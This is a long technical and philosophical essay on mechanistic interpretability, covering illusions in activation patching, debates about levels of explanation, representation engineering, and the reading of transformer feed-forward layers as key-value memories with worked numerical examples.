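Linearity is an assumption about how networks store information, and it is sometimes false. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that they stored a symbol's position in the size of a vector, so that one line could hold several symbols. Other researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models. The circle is less of a problem, because it occupies two directions and an experimenter can patch both at once. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear form, while Sutter and colleagues thought there was strong evidence that some concepts have one. These claims are compatible, because a concept can be present in a non-linear form without the network using it in that form.

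Even a rotation can produce a misleading match. Suppose a layer of the adding network has three neurons that hold A, B and C, and a later step adds all three at once. No part of this network computes A + B separately. A researcher then patches from (4, 7, 9) into (1, 2, 3) along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. A + B is 8 larger in the source, so the patch adds 4 to each of those neurons, and the activations become (5, 6, 3). The network outputs 14, as the first hypothesis predicts. Patching along the direction halfway between the second and third neurons gives 17, as the second hypothesis predicts. Both hypotheses would score 100%. The score shows that the later step responds to A and B through their sum, but it doesn't show that an earlier step has added them. To show that, a researcher would have to find the component that writes the sum.

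*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more troubling case. Suppose a language model uses a certain direction to choose between "is" and "are", and we add a neuron that registers whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. Its activation is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the verb direction has the value −1 when the subject is singular. An experimenter patches from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter", along the direction halfway between the gender neuron and the verb direction. The gender neuron differs by 6 between the sentences, so the patch adds 3 to both values. The verb value rises from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are". The model appears to make verbs plural for women, but the verb changed only because the patch carried part of the gender neuron's difference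 into the verb direction.

In this toy case, patching the gender neuron alone would expose the mistake, because it would have no effect. Real models have no such cleanly separate neuron. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found parasite features in trained models, both for grammatical agreement and for adding two-digit numbers, when it could use linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a related illusion in 2024, in which a patch works by activating a normally dormant pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention that uses such a pathway is not inherently wrong. That may be right if the aim is to control the model, but it is a weaker defence if the aim is to explain how the model reaches its answers without intervention.

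A restriction to linear maps therefore removes the matches that the theorem allows, but some false ones remain. Sun and Toneva (2026) observe in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that alignment with an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for a model to implement it. Further evidence has to come from predictions that the search had no chance to fit. According to Geiger and colleagues, Jing Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that variables located with linear maps help predict how well a model will do on new versions of a task. For example, a model that can determine whether a price in dollars falls between two limits might get the same question in Turkish lira. Roughly, it succeeds when it has matched the new input to the algorithm it already uses.

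For the adding network, a researcher could fit the direction on small numbers and test it on large ones. They could also run the same search on a copy with random weights and on a trained network that gets the sums wrong. If those networks score as well as the original, the map is computing the sums rather than the network.

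## Choosing the level by purpose, and doubts about levels

Someone who tests an algorithm against a network has already decided how coarse the algorithm should be. Causal abstraction doesn't settle that choice, because a detailed algorithm and a coarse one can both match the same network. Some philosophers think the choice depends on what the researcher wants to know, so no level is privileged. Others doubt that the world is organized into levels.

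### Rods, cones and sodium ions

In the theory that Craver developed with William Bechtel, a part is one level below the mechanism it helps to operate. Eronen (2013) argues in *No Levels, No Problems* that the theory gives no good account of when two things are at the same level.

His main example is the retina, which has two kinds of light-sensitive cell, rods and cones. Both contain the same type of ion channel, which does the same job in each. But a channel in a rod and a channel in a cone are parts of different cells, and neither channel contains the other, so the theory gives no sense in which they are at the same level. The same is true of the glutamate molecules that a rod releases and the sites on the next cell where they bind. This is a problem for Craver and Bechtel, who also held that causes and effects are always at the same level, because the glutamate plainly affects the next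 cell.

Alternatively, two things could count as being at the same level if both are parts of the mechanism and neither is inside some smaller part of it. By this rule, the outer segment of a rod cell, which may hold billions of light-catching molecules, is at the same level as a single sodium ion, although they differ in size by a factor of at least ten million. Craver told Eronen that he no longer thinks the theory needs a rule for when things are at the same level, only one for when they are at different levels. Eronen doubts that talk of levels makes sense without both rules.

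Transformers have the same problem. In the smallest GPT-2, an attention head has nearly 200,000 weights and a feed-forward neuron about 1,500. Both can be direct parts of one circuit, but calling them "same-level" adds no information about either.

Eronen would replace levels with two simpler ideas: *composition*, or what is part of what, and *scale*, or how big, fast or strong something is. An account of vision can then mention a molecule changing shape, a cell responding and a retina computing without ranking them. Separating the two ideas also makes it easier to say which causes are puzzling. A whole retina can't cause one of its own rods to fire, but big things often affect small things, as when an elephant crushes a fly.

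Potochnik, in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, argues more broadly that composition, size, speed, mechanism, realisation and abstraction don't line up as people expect. An elephant and a particle of waste are both parts of one ecosystem, despite their difference in size. The solder in one small joint of an old lead pipe deforms very slowly, but the whole water system can then fail suddenly, so the larger event is the faster one. A fish's surroundings and predators help to realise its camouflage, along with the parts of the fish. Each ordering gives us nests of parts inside wholes, but no way to compare one nest with another.

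Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, propose looking at scale and settling for "quasi levels", ranges of scale where one kind of cause dominates. For example, where a species spreads depends mostly on chance over a few metres, on interactions with other species at about a kilometre, on habitat over tens to hundreds of kilometres, and on climate across a continent. Ecologists have to discover the boundaries between these ranges, and the boundaries may differ from one question to another.

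Eronen himself later argued, with Daniel Brooks, that "level" is still useful as a loose guide to framing problems. Potochnik replies that scientists can take a system apart and study the pieces without assigning them to levels. In *Antireductionism Has Outgrown Levels* (2021), she adds that even "levels of explanation" misdescribes how explanations relate to one another.

These doubts are strongest against part-whole levels. Marr's levels are questions about a single system, and Potochnik classes them as degrees of abstraction in describing it. She thinks they are useful only where it makes sense to treat the system as processing information, which few would dispute for an artificial network. So interpretability researchers can keep asking Marr's questions, and can say which heads and neurons belong to which circuit, without claiming that the network as a whole is organised into levels.

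### When further detail stops mattering

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward agrees that no single notion of level captures everything people mean by the word, but he thinks some talk of levels reflects a fact about the world. For example, if we know the temperature of a gas, the position and momentum of each molecule make almost no further difference to its pressure.

He calls this conditional independence or *conditional irrelevance*. Let U be some higher-level variables, L some lower-level ones, and E the effect to explain. L is irrelevant to E, conditional on U, if:

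1. some interventions on U change E;
2. some interventions on L change E; and
3. once an intervention has fixed U, no change to L that is compatible with that value of U changes E.

Suppose four neurons in a language model respond to plural subjects, and later layers use only S, the sum of their activations. The model's score for "are" exceeds its score for "is" by S − 2.

| Activations of the four neurons | S | Lead of "are" over "is" |
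|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 |

The individual neurons do matter, since raising the last one from 1 to 3 increases the lead. But if an experimenter holds S at 4, the lead stays the same however the 4 is divided among the neurons. An explanation of the lead therefore needs to mention only S.

Whether a detail is irrelevant always depends on the effect being explained. If another component reads only the first neuron and uses it to choose between "it" and "they" later in the text, the first and third rows will differ in that choice. Likewise, temperature and pressure are enough to explain much about a gas, but Woodward notes that explaining its specific heat takes quantum mechanics.

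Irrelevance can also be approximate. Suppose any activation above 3 has the same effect on the later layers as an activation of 3. The third row then gives a lead of 1, and S predicts the lead well except when one neuron is unusually active. Woodward accepts such cases if the exceptions are rare or small. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his account, allows for partial autonomy, where some lower-level details matter and others don't.

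Conditional irrelevance is a stronger condition than multiple realisation, which Fodor relied on. Total cholesterol is a standard example of the difference. Many mixtures of LDL and HDL give the same total, so the total is multiply realised. But high LDL raises the risk of heart disease, while high HDL tends to go with a lower risk, so the effect of a rise of 40 in the total depends on the mixture.

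Woodward claims only that we *may* use the higher-level explanation, because it is no worse than the detailed one. Some philosophers think it should be better. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that theories like Woodward's can't show this, because the explanations they favour are either too low-level or so high-level that they are almost empty. Suppose a pigeon pecks when it sees red, and also when someone tickles its chin. "It saw red or someone tickled it" covers every peck but is a poor explanation of any of them. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, replied to criticisms of this kind. Colour and tickling are separate variables, since a blindfold would block the effect of one and not the other, and an account that lumps them together leaves out this difference.

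We usually use higher-level explanations because we have no choice. For example, nobody can calculate the behavior of a gas molecule by molecule, so we need a higher-level description, but whether that description works depends on the gas itself.

### Against one true decomposition

Interpretability researchers often write as if a network had one correct set of parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives examples, including a review that describes the goal as finding "the true, disentangled features" and Sharkey and colleagues' hope of carving networks "at their joints". Williams and colleagues think these researchers assume, without argument, that a network has a single natural decomposition regardless of what we want to explain.

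The assumption affects how researchers read their results. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, divide the same activations into more or fewer features depending on how the researcher sets them up. This looks like a failure if there is one true list of features, but if there isn't, the longer and shorter lists might both be useful. Williams and colleagues want researchers to distinguish real obstacles from problems that arise only because of what they expected an explanation to look like.

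They defend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that cut across one another and serve different aims. A biologist may study an ecosystem, an organ or a molecule, and none of these is the only proper level for a mechanism. Researchers who want to control a neural network's outputs may need to divide it into different parts than those who want to detect deception or predict how it will handle new inputs. On this view, we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

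Williams and colleagues describe levels as mechanisms inside mechanisms, the view that Eronen criticizes. Their pluralism doesn't depend on this view, since a network could have several useful decompositions even if nobody could rank them.

### From the smallest parts up, or from the whole layer

In practice, researchers mostly disagree about where to start. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that explaining large models from neurons and circuits upward is probably hopeless. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the air, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. A large model's weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what they do, Hendrycks and Hiscott say, we could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation will also leave out unusual cases,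 which are often the ones that matter for safety.

They also point to the field's record:

- One test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision, found that the maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset.
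- DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users wrote.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons. In a common version, a researcher runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they tell the model to be honest. Subtracting the average activations at some layer gives a direction:

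$$v = \bar{h}_{honest} - \bar{h}_{dishonest}$$

The researcher can then measure how far new activations lie along $v$, or add a multiple of $v$ while the model runs, as Lippl and colleagues did with their vectors for primitives. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using such methods to make models more honest and harder to attack, and to remove dangerous knowledge. They support working at this scale by noting that models often behave much the same with a whole layer removed.

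The argument about terabytes is persuasive against a short explanation of an entire model, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, as Olah's short description of the curve circuit shows. The argument also applies to representation engineering, because a direction for honesty is one list of numbers and leaves out at least as many odd cases as a circuit does.

The comparison with the weather has a similar gap. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because, given temperature, pressure and wind, the molecules make little further difference to the forecast. Researchers have to show that, given the value along a direction in a network, the finer details also make little further difference. Removing a layer doesn't show this, because a layer can be dispensable even if no single direction in another layer captures what matters.

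In a footnote, Williams and colleagues say that interpretability researchers can safely dismiss the charge of reductionism, because a mechanistic explanation can use parts of any size and smaller parts are no more real or important than larger ones. This seems right, and it means the dispute is partly about terminology. A direction across a whole layer could itself be a component of a mechanism, if a researcher can show what writes to it, what reads from it and what changes when it changes. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about the field's record. If years of work on small parts had produced little of use, that would be a reason to try larger ones, even if mechanisms can have parts of any size.

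### How one team changed its mind

According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called in April 2025 for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, had given sparse autoencoders a lower priority that March, and by the end of the year it had also given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models.

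Nanda (2025) explained the decision in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team now starts from a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on today's models to serve as a proxy for it, and measures progress on that task. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, where adding a vector to the activations worked better than more complex methods. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead" and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

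The post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends "method minimalism", which means first trying prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and designing a new method only when these fail. This takes choosing the level by purpose about as far as it can go, because some problems may not require researchers to look inside the model at all.

One critic, in a forum post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that researchers will keep the methods that beat simple baselines rather than those that produce understanding. The worry is reasonable, though it comes from a single post. Prompting may outperform other methods on every task available today without explaining why the model behaves as it does, and we might want that explanation when the prompts stop working.

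### Wrong, or only unhelpful?

Even if purpose selects the level, it settles only what to explain, for which inputs, and how much error to accept. Whether the explanation is true depends on the network, so nobody can defend a false explanation by saying that it suited their purpose.

A complete list of weights is true but unhelpful to nearly everyone. In Darade and Thorat's base-conversion models, the claim that the output gets its quotient from D's position is false, but a probe at that position could still be useful to someone who only wanted to monitor the quotient.

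So success at prediction, intervention or understanding does not guarantee success at the other two. For example, a vector might make a model's answers more honest by making the model more cautious, so that its answers contain fewer false statements. A company that wants fewer false answers may be satisfied with that, but it would be wrong to say that the vector represents honesty. This mistake could matter when a cautious answer is misleading.

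A researcher could test whether a supposed honesty direction meets Woodward's condition by fixing the activations' position along it, copying the rest of the layer from other prompts, and checking whether the model stays equally honest. If it does, the direction captures most of what matters for honesty on those prompts. If the answers depend heavily on the rest of the layer, the direction is more like total cholesterol, and increasing "honesty" has no definite effect.

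Explanations at different levels also have to agree when they make predictions about the same quantity. In the example of the four neurons, the account that uses only S gives the third row a lead of 2. If the later layers cap activations at 3, the detailed account gives 1, and running the model shows which is right. A linguist who wants to know how the model usually handles plurals may keep using S, because inputs on which the two accounts disagree are rare. An engineer who wants to know whether an attacker could force an error can't ignore those inputs, because the attacker would look for them.

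## The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

Many researchers describe the feed-forward layer as a memory that detects something in the text so far and supplies information associated with it. The description matters because feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Part of the description follows from the layer's equation and is true of any network, while the rest is a claim about what training produces.

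### From two matrices to a list of memories

In the key-value reading, the input weights of hidden neuron $i$ are its *key* $k_i$, and its output weights are its *value* $v_i$. If the rows of a matrix $K$ are the keys, the rows of $V$ are the values and $f$ is the layer's non-linear function, then, leaving out constant terms,

$$FF(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

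The layer compares the input with each key to get a *memory coefficient* $m_i$, then adds up the values, each weighted by its coefficient.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, set this equation beside the neural memory that Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues described in 2015:

$$MN(x) = \text{softmax}(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{x \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{x \cdot k_j}}$$

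The two differ only in the non-linear function. Softmax makes the memories' weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others, while a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, computes each weight separately. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) credit the comparison to Vaswani et al., who introduced the transformer in 2017.

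Suppose a ReLU layer has three memories, its input is $x = (1, 2)$, and we can read each value directly as scores for the words "army", "end" and "base". (In a real model, the value is a vector in the residual stream, and the final matrix turns it into scores.)

| Key | Match with $x$ | Coefficient | Value (army, end, base) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (4, 0, 3) | (4, 0, 3) |
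| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 2, 1.5) | (0, 4, 3) |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| **Sum** | | | | **(4, 4, 6)** |

The layer ranks "base" first, although none of its individual values does. Two of the values rank "army" first and the third ranks "end" first, but both active memories rank "base" second.

With softmax, the coefficients would be 0.26, 0.705 and 0.035, and the output would be (1.21, 1.41, 1.84), so "base" would still have the highest score. If the input doubles to (2, 4), the ReLU layer's output scores all double, so their ranking stays the same. The softmax memory gives 88% of the weight to the second value, and its output becomes (0.49, 1.76, 1.68), so "end" now has the highest score. The phrase "looking something up" fits the softmax memory better, because a stronger input brings it closer to selecting one entry, while a ReLU layer keeps blending its entries in the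 same proportions.

### What the algebra leaves open

None of this depends on training. A layer with random weights also has keys, values and coefficients. In fact, a network doesn't even need two matrices to have a key-value form. Irie and colleagues start from the fact that each step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes a weight matrix by a product of the current input $x_t$ and an error signal $e_t$. After training from starting weights $W_0$, the matrix gives

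$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_t (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t$$

so the past inputs act as keys and the error signals as values. Suppose a single output starts with zero weights, and training on inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) produces error signals of 0.5 and −0.2. The weights are now (0.3, −0.2), and a new input of (2, 1) gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. We get the same answer from the "memory" of training. The new input's match with the first training input is 2 and its match with the second is 3, and 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4.

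This mathematics dates from the 1960s and applies to any linear layer trained in this way. Irie and colleagues also note that the key-value form isn't unique, because we can factor the same trained matrix into other, more compact memories. But in the feed-forward layer, the non-linear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which gives us a reason to treat the neurons' own weights as the keys.

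Even so, the scale of a key is arbitrary in a ReLU layer. For any positive number $c$,

$$f\big(x \cdot (c\,k_i)\big)\,\frac{v_i}{c} = f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Multiplying the second key in the example by 10, to (0, 10), and dividing its value by 10, to (0, 0.2, 0.15), raises the coefficient from 2 to 20. The contribution is still (0, 4, 3), so no experiment on the layer's output could detect the change. A large coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a memory matters. The coefficient times the length of the value is a safer measure, since rescaling doesn't affect it. In the original layer, the second memory has twice the coefficient of the first, but both contributions have a length of 5.

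Rescaling also preserves some facts that the key-value reading needs. At any scale, the same texts activate a key most and the same words rank highest under its value. Researchers can therefore ask what a key detects and which words its value makes more likely, and the answers depend on training.

### What activates a key

Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects some pattern in the preceding text and that its value represents which words tend to come next. They tested this on a 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer had 4,096 memories, for a total of 65,536.

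1. They picked ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in all.
2. They split the training text into sentences and computed each key's coefficient at every position, so that "I love dogs" gave a coefficient for "I", for "I love" and for the whole sentence.
3. For each key, they kept the 25 openings with the highest coefficients.
4. A graduate student in language processing looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared, and labelled each one "shallow", such as a repeated word, or "semantic", such as a common topic.

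The annotators found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the openings fitted at least one pattern. One key in layer 1 responded most to text ending in "substitutes", while a key in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more common in higher layers.

To check this division, the team took 1,600 keys and the 50 openings that activated each one most, and removed the first word, the last word or a random word from each opening. Removing the last word changed the coefficients most, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers, as we would expect if the keys there depend less on exact wording.

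Models that write computer code show a similar order across layers. Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, examined two such models with 2.7 billion parameters each. Keys in early layers mostly responded to particular keywords. A key in layer 14 of one model responded to several mathematical functions and also to a comment that contained a formula. But the top examples for some keys had no common theme. For one key in layer 29, they included code for reading data, a description of an image and the start of a class definition.

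Even a clear theme can be hard to interpret. Geva and colleagues list all 25 openings for a key in layer 5. Most end in "press", which sometimes means pushing a button on a game controller and sometimes journalists. One ends in "news". The annotator recorded two patterns, the word "press" and the topic of news, and either could be a by-product of the other.

A larger problem is that the annotators saw little of each key's activity. On a typical input, 10% to 50% of the memories in a layer had a coefficient above zero, so the average memory is active at 10% to 50% of positions, or at least ten million positions in the training text. The annotators read only 25 of these for each key. Their patterns describe the key's strongest responses, but it might respond more weakly to many other things that also affect the output.

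### What a value favours

Geva and colleagues read each value by multiplying it by the model's final matrix, as the logit lens does with the residual stream, which gives every word a score. They then took the text that most activated the matching key and checked whether its next word was the one with the highest score. Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

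So the agreement rate was thousands of times higher than chance, but more than 96% of memories still showed no agreement. In one strong match, a value in layer 15 favours "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that most activated its key. But of the 100 values with the most confident predictions, only 46 matched the next word in at least one of their 50 texts.

The team suggests that a low rate in the early layers might only mean that those layers store information in a form that the final matrix can't read. A low rate also needn't count against the layer as a whole, because its output combines many values. In the worked example, no single value ranks "base" first, but their combination does. When the researchers ran the model on 4,000 new texts, each layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every one of its memories in at least about 68% of cases. Where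 at least one memory had the same top-ranked word as the layer, that word was a common one such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, so individual memories may handle a few very frequent continuations by themselves.

If most values don't predict the next word, they might do something less specific. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, asked whether the words that a value favours have something in common. Annotators looked at the top 30 words for 160 values from the WikiText model and 120 from GPT-2, and noted any theme that at least four words shared. One value in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The team repeated the exercise with random vectors of similar size and with the summed outputs of whole layers:

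| Share of top words that fit a theme | WikiText model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole layer outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

(The figures for values and layer outputs leave out themes that consist only of punctuation and very common words.)

The random vectors are an important control because people find patterns in lists of unrelated words. Such patterns account for over 40% of the score here. The difference between GPT-2's values and random vectors is greater for themes of meaning, which covered 24.9% of the top words for the values and 4% for the random vectors. Themes also appeared in every layer, including those where the values had failed to predict the next word. An early value for food and drink could add topic information that later layers use, without making "coffee" the next word.

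The bottom row is harder to interpret. The researchers think it justifies splitting the output into single values, because these are easier to read than their sum. But the layer adds only the sum to the residual stream, so later layers can't access the 4,096 contributions separately. The most readable description of the layer therefore doesn't describe what the rest of the network receives.

### Raising some words or lowering others

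Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that when a feed-forward layer changed the model's top word, the new top word was rarely the one the layer itself scored highest. It was usually a third word, a compromise between the layer's output and what was already in the residual stream. They suggested that the layer might work by ruling out the current top word.

The 2022 study tested this idea. If $e_w$ is the row of the final matrix for word $w$, adding one memory's contribution to the stream changes the word's probability as follows:

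$$p(w) \propto e^{\,e_w \cdot x}\; e^{\,m_i\, (e_w \cdot v_i)}$$

Each memory multiplies the probability of every word by some factor, and the model then rescales the results to add up to 1. If "army", "end" and "base" were equally likely beforehand, the worked example's scores of 4, 4 and 6 would give "base" a probability of 79% and "army" and "end" about 11% each.

For each layer, Geva and colleagues chose the ten memories with the largest product of coefficient and value length, the measure that rescaling doesn't affect. In a larger GPT-2, words that rose to first place and stayed there got an average score of 1.3 from these memories, and 8.5 from the memory that scored them highest. Words that lost first place got 0.1 on average and 4.0 from the highest-scoring memory. The researchers concluded that memories mainly promote words, and that a word loses first place because others overtake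 it.

The numbers show that a few memories push winning words strongly. The claim that losing words aren't pushed down is weaker, because it depends on where we put zero. If we subtract 6 from every score in the example, (4, 4, 6) becomes (−2, −2, 0). The probabilities are the same, but now the layer seems to leave "base" alone and suppress the other two words. Adding the same vector to every row of the final matrix likewise shifts all of these scores without changing the model's predictions. Whether we describe the layer as promoting some words or suppressing others is therefore partly a convention, even though its effect on one word relative to another is a fact about the model.

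The pattern was also different in the last few layers, where some dominant memories greatly lowered the leading word's score. Most of these extreme scores came from under 2% of the values, including a group in the upper layers that favours very unlikely words. The researchers think this group may leave the ranking of the top words unchanged once the model's answer is settled.

### Switching memories on and off

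Most of the evidence so far comes from watching the model. Researchers have also changed memories directly.

Geva and colleagues chose ten values in GPT-2 whose top words were reassuring, such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3, which is relatively high. They gave the model 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Blocking a list of banned words reduced it only to 46.9%. Fixing the coefficients made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

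The result supports the claim that we can learn something about a value's effects from its top words. But when an automatic toxicity grader chose the ten values, the share fell only to 52.7%, so the size of the drop depended heavily on which values the researchers picked. Fixing a coefficient at a high level at every position also shows only what a value can do, not whether GPT-2 normally uses these memories to keep its text polite or what their keys respond to.

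Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, come closer to testing both ends of a memory. They worked with a speech model trained to recognise who is speaking. First they found feed-forward neurons that were active for many speech sounds from women but not for those from men, and the reverse. Then they replaced the values of each group with zeros:

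| Values erased | Rise in error for men | Rise in error for women |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons for men's voices | 22.43 | 2.24 |
| Neurons for women's voices | 4.1 | 18.58 |

Each group of neurons mattered mainly for the voices that activated it, so the activity of these keys predicted well what the model would lose without them. However, the test covered only whole groups, and single neurons within a group may do different things.

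Haider and colleagues tried something similar with code. They masked keys that had responded strongly to chosen libraries and functions, including NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The models became notably worse at completing code that used these, with little effect on other code. The team infers that the knowledge is "highly localized". This is doubtful, because their search found NumPy code among the top 50 examples for 114,020 of one model's 327,680 keys. If they masked all of these, they removed over a third of the keys, and the experiment would show only that the remaining keys weren't enough to complete NumPy code as well as before.

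### Gated layers have two keys

The WikiText model uses ReLU and GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother version of it. Many newer models have a *gated* feed-forward layer instead. According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), a gated design called SwiGLU has become common in language models, including the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and the layer multiplies the two results:

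$$FF(x) = \sum_i \text{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Swish is close to ReLU for large inputs, but it is slightly negative when its input is a little below zero. The output is still a sum of coefficients times values, so the main equation survives. What changes is the coefficient. Take a neuron with $g = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$:

| Input $x$ | $\text{Swish}(g \cdot x)$ | $u \cdot x$ | Coefficient |
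|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.73 | 2 | 1.46 |
| (1, −2) | 0.73 | −2 | −1.46 |
| (−1, 2) | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 |
| (−1, −2) | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 |

A memory in a ReLU layer either adds its value or adds nothing, but a memory in a gated layer can add its value on one input and subtract it on another. So a researcher who studies a gated layer by collecting only the texts with the highest coefficients will miss the texts on which the memory subtracts its value.

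The signs are partly arbitrary too. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ doesn't change the neuron's output, because the two reversals cancel. A value that promotes "coffee" and "tea" could equally have suppressed them, with $u_i$ reversed to match. So a value in a gated layer has no meaning on its own, even when its top words share a clear theme.

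Papers also disagree about which weights are the key. *MemoryLLM* (2026) treats $u_i$ as the key and $g_i$ as a gate that amplifies or suppresses the memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) and *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) reverse these roles. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) calls the output of the $u_i$ weights the "value stream", although these weights belong to the input side in the key-value reading. The disagreement is harmless if researchers look for texts with a large coefficient, but it could mislead someone who looks only for texts that match the weights they call the key.

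### Does the reading survive in gated models?

Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. If a neuron's output weights point in roughly the same direction as its $u_i$ weights, the neuron strengthens something already in the residual stream. They call this *enrichment*. If the two directions are roughly opposite, the neuron removes what it detects, which they call *depletion*.

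In all 12 models, enrichment was typical of the early-middle layers, while the last layers tended towards depletion. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, about a quarter of neurons wrote to a direction close to one they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half did. This makes the memory comparison less natural for those neurons, because a lookup normally returns something that wasn't in the query. But the input and output directions were almost never the same, and a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could also score as enrichment if the model represents the two words similarly.

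The two sets of input weights, by contrast, were usually close to perpendicular, even when both seemed to detect the same thing. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well" when both sets of input weights indicate that "well" is likely. In the sampled texts, it was most active at the "Oh" of an "Oh, well". Gerstner and Schütze call this *double checking*. It might help by letting a neuron respond to a narrower set of inputs. The neuron in the table above has a strongly positive coefficient only when both inputs are strongly positive, whereas a ReLU neuron with the key (1, 0) responds to any input whose first number is positive.

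These results come almost entirely from examining weights, and the two researchers leave ablation to future work. The results do show that findings about older models may not carry over to newer ones. In GPT-2, which has no gates, other researchers had found depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers.

Ye and colleagues repeated the older test, in which someone reads the texts that most activate a neuron. They sampled 50 neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a gated model from Google. An annotator found a concept behind eight of them, a surface pattern behind six, and neither behind the other 36. In the WikiText model, by contrast, every key had shown a pattern. Features from a sparse autoencoder did about as well as the Gemma neurons.

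Gating may not explain the difference. The earlier annotators had 25 texts for each key and could record a pattern that appeared in only three of them, while Ye and colleagues' annotator saw ten texts and looked for a clear overall pattern. The models also differ in size and training data. Still, the result is a reason not to quote the WikiText figures as descriptions of current models.

The same study also tested models with random weights, a control that the 2020 experiment lacked. A language model wrote a summary of what activates each neuron, then used the summary to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. The average score was 0.71 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.68 for a version with random weights. For Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 0.75 and 0.66. Much of what makes a neuron's activity easy to summarise is apparently there before training, perhaps because even random weights respond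 differently to different words. An account of what a trained key has learned needs to score further above the random-weight baseline than these summaries did.

Ye and colleagues also kept only the ten largest activations in a layer and set the rest to zero. These ten accounted for 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, and correcting for the lengths of the values made no difference. Describing only a few dominant memories therefore leaves out most of what the layer does in these models.

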